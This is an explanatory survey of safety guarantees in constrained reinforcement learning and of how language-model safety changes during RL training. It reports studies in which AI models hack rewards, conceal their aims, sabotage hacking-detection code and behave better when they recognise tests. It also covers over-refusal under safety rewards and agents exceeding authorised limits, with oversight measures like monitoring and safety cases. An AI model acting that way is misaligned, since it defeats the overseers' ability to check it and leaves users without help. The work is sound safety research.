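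However, the proven rate is slow. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) lists it as K^0.93 for both regret and violation. If training is 100 times longer, K^0.93 is 72 times larger, so the bound on the average violation per episode falls by only 28%.

The paper's own algorithm, FlexDOME, combines damping with a safety margin. In the toy model, a margin of 4 (training with a budget of 21 instead of 25) would bring the damped cost to exactly 25. FlexDOME reduces the damping and the margin together over time, so the policy can approach the real budget without going over it.

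OptPess-PrimalDual also has a shrinking margin, but its margins only have to offset the errors in total. Suppose the error in episode k is 10/√k in odd episodes and zero in even ones, and the margin is always 6/√k. Over 10,000 episodes, the errors add up to about 1,000 and the margins to about 1,200, so the signed total is below zero. Yet every odd episode exceeds the budget, by a total of about 400. Zuo and colleagues instead choose a margin that shrinks no faster than each source of error, so that after a start-up period it covers the error in every episode. The total excess then stays constant apart from logarithmic factors.

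This protection reduces reward. FlexDOME's margin is inversely proportional to the sixth root of the episode number, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about 64 times as many episodes. The resulting regret over K episodes grows as K^(5/6), so training 100 times longer multiplies it by about 46. The total violation, though nearly constant, can also be large. During the start-up period the margin may be so large that no policy satisfies the tightened budget, and the proof allows the largest possible violation in each of those episodes.

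Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode, using five seeds. Its violations stayed near zero. An ordinary multiplier method and UOpt-RPGPD, a damped method from 2024, kept adding violations when they also had to learn the limit from noisy observations. With a known limit, FlexDOME was still safer but had slightly more regret than UOpt-RPGPD. Removing the damping brought the swings back, which supports the explanation of how FlexDOME works. But the experiments used only a hundred-thousandth of the margin in the theory, because the full margin was too cautious to be practical, so the theorem doesn't cover the version that produced these results. At the proven rate, the margin would take 10³⁰ times as many episodes to shrink that far.

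Li and colleagues extended the zero-violation guarantee to tasks with several rewards, such as speed and energy use. Like OptPess-LP, their algorithm needs a strictly safe policy and its cost, and with high probability every policy it executes meets the constraint. Each executed policy is a random mix of the safe policy and a new candidate. The algorithm picks one of the two at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Suppose the safe policy costs 5, the candidate has a pessimistic cost of 45 and the budget is 25. The algorithm picks each with probability one half, so the expected cost is at most 25. The guarantee covers only the mix, so the candidate may cost 45 in every episode in which the robot uses it.

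The guarantee also has a version for limits on single steps, but those limits still apply to an average over episodes. For the wheeled robot, such a limit could keep the probability of being in a hazard zone at step 40 below 2%, but the robot could still be in the zone at that step in some episodes. If nobody knows a safe policy, the algorithm first uses a number of episodes to find one. Violations can occur during that search, but with high probability none occur afterwards, however long training continues.

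The table compares the guarantees. All of them hold with high probability for problems with finitely many states and actions, and the rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Total violation | Can violations cancel? | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear program | a feasible policy exists | √K | no | √K |
| Efroni and colleagues, multiplier | a strictly safe policy exists | √K | yes | √K |
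| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-LP | a strictly safe policy and its cost | zero | no | √K |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual | the cost of some strictly safe policy | constant | yes | √K |
| Müller and colleagues | a strictly safe policy exists | K^0.93 | no | K^0.93 |
| Zuo and colleagues, FlexDOME | the size of the gap below the budget | nearly constant | no | K^(5/6) |
| Li and colleagues | a strictly safe policy and its cost | zero | no | final policy within about 1/√K of the best |

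Only OptPess-LP and the method of Li and colleagues keep every policy within the budget from the first episode, and both need a safe policy to start with. The other bounds without cancellation cover the policies that the robot actually runs, but they limit only the sum of the violations, so an engineer can't use them to determine whether the next policy is safe.

### The data needed for exact satisfaction

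An engineer may accept a final policy that exceeds the budget slightly. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022), Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári calculate how much data this tolerance saves. They assume a simulator that can try any action in any state on request. For S states, A actions and discount factor γ, the number of samples needed is roughly

- SA / [(1 − γ)³ ε²] if the policy may lose ε of reward and exceed the budget by ε
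- SA / [(1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²] if it may lose ε of reward but must meet the budget exactly

where ζ is the gap between the budget and the cost of the safest policy. The first figure is the same as for a problem without constraints. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for exact satisfaction, so in the worst case no algorithm can do much better.

Exact satisfaction therefore takes 1 / [(1 − γ)² ζ²] times as much data. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible discounted cost is 100, and the factor depends on the gap as follows:

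| Gap ζ | 50 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times as much data | 4 | 25 | 400 | 10,000 |

The factor comes from the margin needed to satisfy the constraint exactly. To be sure of meeting the budget, the algorithm must aim below it by a margin m larger than the error in its cost estimates. It can lower the cost by m by following the safest policy in a share m/ζ of episodes. Each of those episodes can lose up to 1/(1 − γ) of reward, so the average loss stays below ε only if m is at most ε ζ (1 − γ). The error in the cost estimates must therefore be smaller than ε ζ (1 − γ), and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

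These figures concern only the safety of the final policy. An algorithm that tries any action in any state of a simulator will also try the dangerous ones, and the figures don't include that harm. A physical robot would have to collect the same information without trying them.

### From finite problems to neural networks

None of the bounds in the table applies directly to a neural network that controls a robot. Their size depends on the number of states, which is enormous even for simple machines. The network for the TurtleBot3 robot had 21 inputs, so dividing each into just ten ranges gives 10²¹ states. The regret bound for OptPess-LP grows with the 1.5th power of the number of states.

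The computation also becomes impractical as the number of states grows. The more accurate of the two linear programs of Efroni and colleagues has about S²AH variables, where H is the number of steps per episode. The problem with 20 states has about 10,000 variables, and one with 1,000 states and the same number of actions and steps would have about 25 million. Kushwaha and colleagues likewise describe linear programming as efficient for moderately sized problems but not directly applicable to large ones.

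Error allowances based on visit counts shrink only when the robot returns to the same state, and a robot with continuous sensor readings almost never sees the same state twice. It has to assume that similar states have similar costs, which is the smoothness assumption. A known safe policy therefore removes the need for smoothness only in problems small enough for the robot to revisit states. ActSafe and the method of Wendl and colleagues need both a known safe policy and smoothness.

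Liu and colleagues cite a result by Ding and colleagues that extends beyond tables to problems that are linear in a fixed list of features. Its bounds on regret and violation depend on the number of features instead of the number of states, but both grow with √K. The result doesn't cover neural networks, because they learn their features during training. The proofs for OptPess-LP and the linear programs also don't cover training by gradient steps, because they assume that the algorithm finds the exact best policy under its current estimates. CPO's bound on the cost of each new policy does apply to neural networks, but it is usually too loose to be useful.

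The ideas behind the finite methods are easier to transfer to neural networks than their guarantees. FlexDOME's shrinking margin amounts to a budget that starts low and rises during training, which Simmer uses with neural networks. A robot with a neural policy can also choose at random between a safe policy and a new candidate, as in the method of Li and colleagues. The weak point is the pessimistic estimate of the candidate's cost, which may be too low when it comes from a network. Suppose the safe policy has a cost of 5 and the network's estimate for the candidate is 45, but the candidate's true cost is 85. Running the candidate in half of the episodes then gives an expected cost of 45 instead of 25.

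The cost of a safe policy is the easiest of these methods' assumptions to check, because an engineer can run the policy and measure it. Checking a smoothness constant beyond the safe set would mean taking the robot where it might be harmed. Li and colleagues give a rule for how long to measure before exploration starts. For a policy with a cost of 5, a budget of 25, episodes of 1,000 steps and a planned total of a million episodes, the rule requires about 205,000 episodes of measurement at 95% confidence. Ray and colleagues trained the wheeled robot for only about 10,000 episodes. The rule requires so many because it allows for episodes in which all 1,000 steps are unsafe. If the safe policy's episodes always end once their cost reaches 50, the same formula requires only about 510.

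## How safety changes while language models are trained by reinforcement learning

A language model is a policy that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given a request (the prompt) and the text written so far. One complete answer is an episode. A driving simulator can measure a policy's constraint violations by counting the steps it spends in a hazard zone, but no sensor detects whether an answer helps someone commit a crime, and people disagree about what counts as harmful help. Researchers therefore give a checkpoint a fixed set of harmful requests and have a judge, usually another language model, label the answers.

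In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) define the unsafe rate as the fraction of responses that a judge labels unsafe. The rate depends on the prompts, the judge and the model's settings. Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and this reasoning can contain harmful instructions even if the answer is a refusal. Latif and colleagues therefore report one rate for final answers alone and another for reasoning and answer together. They also record how often the model gave a final answer at all, because a missing answer isn't a refusal.

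Two judges can disagree about whether a model's answers became more or less harmful during training. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) had two judges rate the same answers, which a model gave to 178 hate-speech prompts before and after training. The share of answers the first judge rated harmful fell from 42% to 34%, but the second judge's average harmfulness score rose from 2.14 to 2.30 on a scale from 0 to 4. Neither change is much larger than its sampling error.

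When a model only writes text, an unsafe answer during training hurts nobody. A model with tools can run code, change files and contact other computers, so it can do damage while it is still learning. *The Missing Half* (2026) tracks such risks over 60 training steps. When the reward depended only on code quality, harmful code still became rarer. The model wasn't skilled enough to hide a harmful function inside a working program, so its harmful code failed the task and received little reward. *The Missing Half* warns that a more capable model might write code that is harmful and still completes the task. Adding a reward for following instructions made the risk score rise during training.

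### Reward over-optimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Its score serves as the reward. The reward model is most reliable on answers similar to those people compared. As training continues, the policy moves towards whatever scores highest, including answers the reward model overrates. Reward over-optimisation occurs when the measured reward keeps rising while the quality people wanted falls.

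Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate every checkpoint would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of the people. Its labels trained smaller proxy models, and the policy learned from a proxy. Relative to its starting value, the gold score followed the curve

R(D) = D (α − β ln D),

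where D is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks where ln D = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where ln D = α/β. Whatever the constants, a policy that has moved e ≈ 2.7 times as far as the best checkpoint has therefore lost everything it gained. The proxy score gives no warning, because it is still high. Larger proxies did better. A penalty on KL divergence worked much like stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

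Training with a safety reward can make a model refuse harmless questions. In early runs in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), training only on harmful prompts quickly brought the safety reward close to its maximum, and the answers became very short. Mixing in harmless prompts, with a separate reward for helpfulness, gave a better balance between safety and refusals. *Safety Instincts* (2025) uses the model's own confidence as the reward. The model at first improved at both mathematics and safety, but it began to refuse some harmless questions once safety levelled off. The paper suggests using a checkpoint from the middle of training.

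A test that contains only harmful prompts would miss this decline, because it counts every refusal as a success. A model could pass it by refusing everything, just as the humanoid met its speed limit by hardly moving. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a reward that rules out needless refusals by giving 1 only to answers that are safe and also meet a helpfulness requirement.

### Reward hacking and wider misbehaviour

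For mathematics and programming, a simple program can replace the reward model by comparing an answer with the known solution or running tests on the code. These verifiable rewards still measure something slightly different from what the designer wants. For example, a model can pass a badly written test by storing the expected outputs in its code instead of solving the problem. Earning reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

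*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) examines what else changes in a model that learns reward hacking. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about hacks, through synthetic documents or in the prompt, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be exploitable. Misbehaviour on unrelated tests rose around when the model learned to hack, although training did not reward that misbehaviour. By the end, the model reasoned about concealing its aims in about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals. In 12% of attempts, it sabotaged code meant to detect reward hacking.

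Ordinary RLHF made this model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted with tools. Anthropic found three measures that worked:

- preventing the hacks
- using more varied prompts in safety training
- inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt states that hacking is acceptable in this setting

Inoculation prompting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still hacked in nearly every case. The experiment showed that hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, but it did not measure how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose exploitable tasks and told the model about the hacks.

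*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model was trained for 24 steps, with five runs per condition, on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so passing required a hack. The paper's misalignment score averages ten components, including whether the model would frame a colleague to gain influence. In runs that learned to hack, the score rose alongside the hacking rate, which reached about 100%, but there was no such rise in runs that never learned to hack. Models trained on a repaired version of the tasks also had lower scores, so reinforcement learning by itself doesn't explain the misbehaviour.

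The evidence on inoculation prompting is less consistent. In this replication, it kept the misalignment score close to that of models that never hacked. But Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit on the models it tested.

Jose and Stastny also tried to protect the model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present hacking as compatible with good behaviour. After learning to hack, models trained on these documents had higher misalignment scores (0.37 to 0.55 per run) than hacking models without them (0.25 to 0.36). There were only four runs with the documents and five without, but the ranges don't overlap. The documents had seemed to work because the model spoke favourably of hacking before reinforcement learning, even when challenged, but those stated views were a poor guide to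 its later behaviour.

### Does ordinary training make models less safe?

Most training on verifiable rewards doesn't use deliberately broken tests. Cho and colleagues used five sets of harmful prompts to test models before and after such training on mathematics or code. The share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, raised that share by about 25 points. The researchers conclude that training on verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without weakening safety.

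The average combines very different starting models. The table shows the share of harmful answers on the largest set of 1,000 prompts. GRPO and REINFORCE++ are reinforcement learning algorithms, and "Instruct" models have already been trained to follow instructions.

| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
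| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | code, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | mathematics, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | mathematics, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

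The average improvement on this set comes entirely from the two runs that started with the least safe model. In the other four reinforcement learning runs, the rate of harmful answers rose by 2.8 points on average. The safest starting model gave 58 more harmful answers per 1,000 prompts after training, an increase of nearly four standard errors. Its rate hardly changed on the four smaller sets, which have between 40 and 178 prompts each. The study therefore supports the smaller claim that reinforcement learning did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning.

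Cho and colleagues also derive a condition under which safety should survive. For a given prompt, let g(r) be the probability that a response of type r succeeds and s(r) the probability that it is safe. Training maximises success minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. At the optimum, the probability of each type is its starting probability multiplied by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The share of safe responses then changes by

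Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's responses. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

The 32B model was trained with a β of only 0.001, so even a weak relation between safety and success could matter. At the optimum, a type of response that succeeds one percentage point more often would get e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight, even if it were less safe. Stopping early probably protected these models more than the KL penalty did. The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so learning mathematics can change how it answers a harmful request.

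### Changes between checkpoints

Comparing only the first and last policies can hide changes that happened during training. The developers of OLMo 3, an open family of language models, released checkpoints from several stages of training, and Latif and colleagues tested twelve of them. The Instruct branch answers directly, while the Think branch writes out its reasoning first. Both start from the same base model and go through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and then reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the checkpoints' final answers were unsafe on two sets of harmful prompts.

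| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The Instruct model was safest after supervised fine-tuning. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. Someone who compared only the supervised and final Instruct checkpoints might blame reinforcement learning for an increase that DPO caused.

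Another group of OLMo checkpoints went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The base model had an unsafe rate of 39.0% on SORRY-Bench. The rates after reinforcement learning depended heavily on the training data and objective: 10.3% for instruction following, 25.7% for code, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for general tasks. Latif and colleagues tested one response per prompt and one released model for each type of data, so their results don't show how much these rates would vary between training runs.

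More frequent tests show swings like those of cost multipliers. *StepSafe* (2026) trains agents to intervene before a harmful action and tests them every 10 steps over the first 250 steps, with 750 episodes per test. One comparison method, a version of GRPO that scores whole episodes, became more useful but prevented fewer attacks, while another, GiGPO, swung between usefulness and prevention. After step 150, the combined score of StepSafe's method varied less than half as much as GRPO's.

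How well a model stays safe during reinforcement learning also depends on its earlier training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) compares an ordinary Qwen3-4B base model with one that had extra safety training at an intermediate stage. One GRPO run for each model used a mixture of safety and general prompts, and another used 5,000 general prompts with no safety reward. Leaving out the safety prompts lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points for the ordinary model but by only 1.4 for the model with extra safety training. Usefulness hardly changed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) has a similar aim but works during reinforcement learning, looking for policies whose safety reward stays high when later fine-tuning changes them.

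Measured safety also depends on whether the model reasons in writing during the test. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off, without changing the networks. Switching it on raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes, by 1.7 to 9.1 points. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a possible reason, based on a model that had learned mathematical reasoning through supervised fine-tuning. The model's internal signals at first marked a request as harmful, but this signal weakened and the tendency to comply grew as the model gave itself reasons to answer. If a newly trained model reasons by default and its predecessor did not, part of the measured change in safety may come from the longer reasoning.

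These results explain much of the disagreement. Some studies start with a poorly protected model, which has little safety to lose, and others add safety prompts, which can preserve the safety a model already has. To show that reinforcement learning leaves safety unchanged, researchers need to test well-protected models on large prompt sets, preferably at many checkpoints.

### Safe RLHF and its successors

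Dai and colleagues applied a cost multiplier to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Human raters judged helpfulness and harmfulness separately. One set of labels trained a reward model R and the other a cost model C, which gives positive values to harmful answers and negative values to harmless ones. Training then maximised the average reward while keeping the average cost within a limit. The signal for each answer was

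(R − λC) / (1 + λ),

where λ rises when the average cost is too high, as in PPOLag. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the signal steady as λ grows. After three rounds applied to a model called Alpaca-7B, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts had fallen from 53% to about 2.5%.

A limit on average harm allows very cautious answers to offset harmful ones. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). Their method penalises the excess over the limit on each prompt separately, just as cumulative violation counts the excess at each checkpoint.

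Neither method removes the risk of over-optimisation, because C is also a learned model. The policy may find harmful answers that C rates as harmless. Since λ is adjusted using only C's estimates of cost, a limit on measured cost would then no longer limit actual harm.

Some newer methods combine safety and usefulness with fixed weights instead. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvolve*, train agents with tools on three kinds of task. On ordinary tasks, the reward measures usefulness (U), and on harmful requests it measures safety (S). When a web page or file contains a hidden malicious instruction, the reward is

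λ_U U + λ_S S + λ_US U S,

with the same constants in every run. The last term gives extra reward for completing the user's task and ignoring the attack. With a small Qwen model, attacks succeeded in 0.79% of cases, down from 2.37%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 59.8% to 61.9%. Part of this gain may come from revised instructions and stored safety procedures, because Mao and colleagues improved those as well as the network. Fixed weights avoid the delayed reaction of a multiplier but are as unpredictable as any fixed penalty.

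Training can also fail to improve safety because the data contain no safe answers. GRPO generates several answers to one prompt and compares the reward of each with the group's average. If all the answers are equally unsafe, there is no difference to learn from. Latif and colleagues had this problem with their method for restoring safety, which tests small random changes to the network and moves towards those with the highest reward. To get more safe answers, they added a safety instruction to the prompt during training and removed it for the tests. The method needed only 30 different training prompts and made one 3B model considerably safer while largely preserving its accuracy in mathematics.

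Safety training may have little effect on other abilities. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), a model scored 49.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, before safety training. It scored 47.5% after supervised safety training, about three questions fewer, and 49.7% after reinforcement learning.

### When training changes the test

Tests of checkpoints are informative only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or at least states in its reasoning, that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, September 2025) reports that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. It also presents evidence that awareness of a test makes models less likely to act covertly.

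A model that gets better at recognising tests can therefore appear to become safer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 2% to 20.6%, its measured rate of misbehaviour falls by about a fifth, from 9.8% to 7.9%, although it would behave no better in use. Researchers can count how often a model mentions being tested, but it may also recognise tests without saying so.

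Written reasoning is useful evidence of what a model is trying to do, but training can make it less reliable. If the reward penalises suspicious reasoning, a model can learn to leave it out without changing how it acts. OpenAI's guidelines from September 2026 recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express. For harmful requests, the method of Latif and colleagues instead bases a quarter of the reward on how safe the reasoning looks. This addresses a problem with open models, whose users can read harmful instructions in the reasoning. But it also means that a fall in unsafe reasoning may partly reflect the model learning not to write it down.

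### Requiring safety evidence before and during training

In 2026, several AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing acted outside the limits set for them. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run with their most advanced models, ideally as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal extends the idea from the finished system to the training run.

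Under the guidelines, according to the Indian Express, developers should avoid rewarding hacks, penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, and track how often models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. They should also monitor agents live and keep records that cannot be altered. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and each manager should have a veto. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

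On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI acknowledged that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends mostly on monitoring and isolated environments without live internet access, much as a safety filter protects a robot whose network is still unsafe.

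These measures slow development. In the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing work it covers. A second halt in September stopped training and evaluation of the most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised.

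The statements promise a process but do not guarantee that a model stays safe during training. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the complexity of new models makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A review covers only the evidence available at the time, and the model keeps changing as training continues. Monitoring can catch later problems, but with a delay. Under the rules from August, an alert could take up to 30 minutes, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. By November, OpenAI could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but a person or an automated system still had to give that instruction.

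OpenAI also decides whether its own evidence is good enough, and the managers with a veto work for the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards even during development for models that reach the highest risk level, but the company's leadership may reject its internal safety group's recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions.

Outside researchers now have some access to the training process. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which can receive checkpoints and training data where an assessment requires them. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at the company, and one of the claims it will assess is that training did not reward attempts to subvert human control. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.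 Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.
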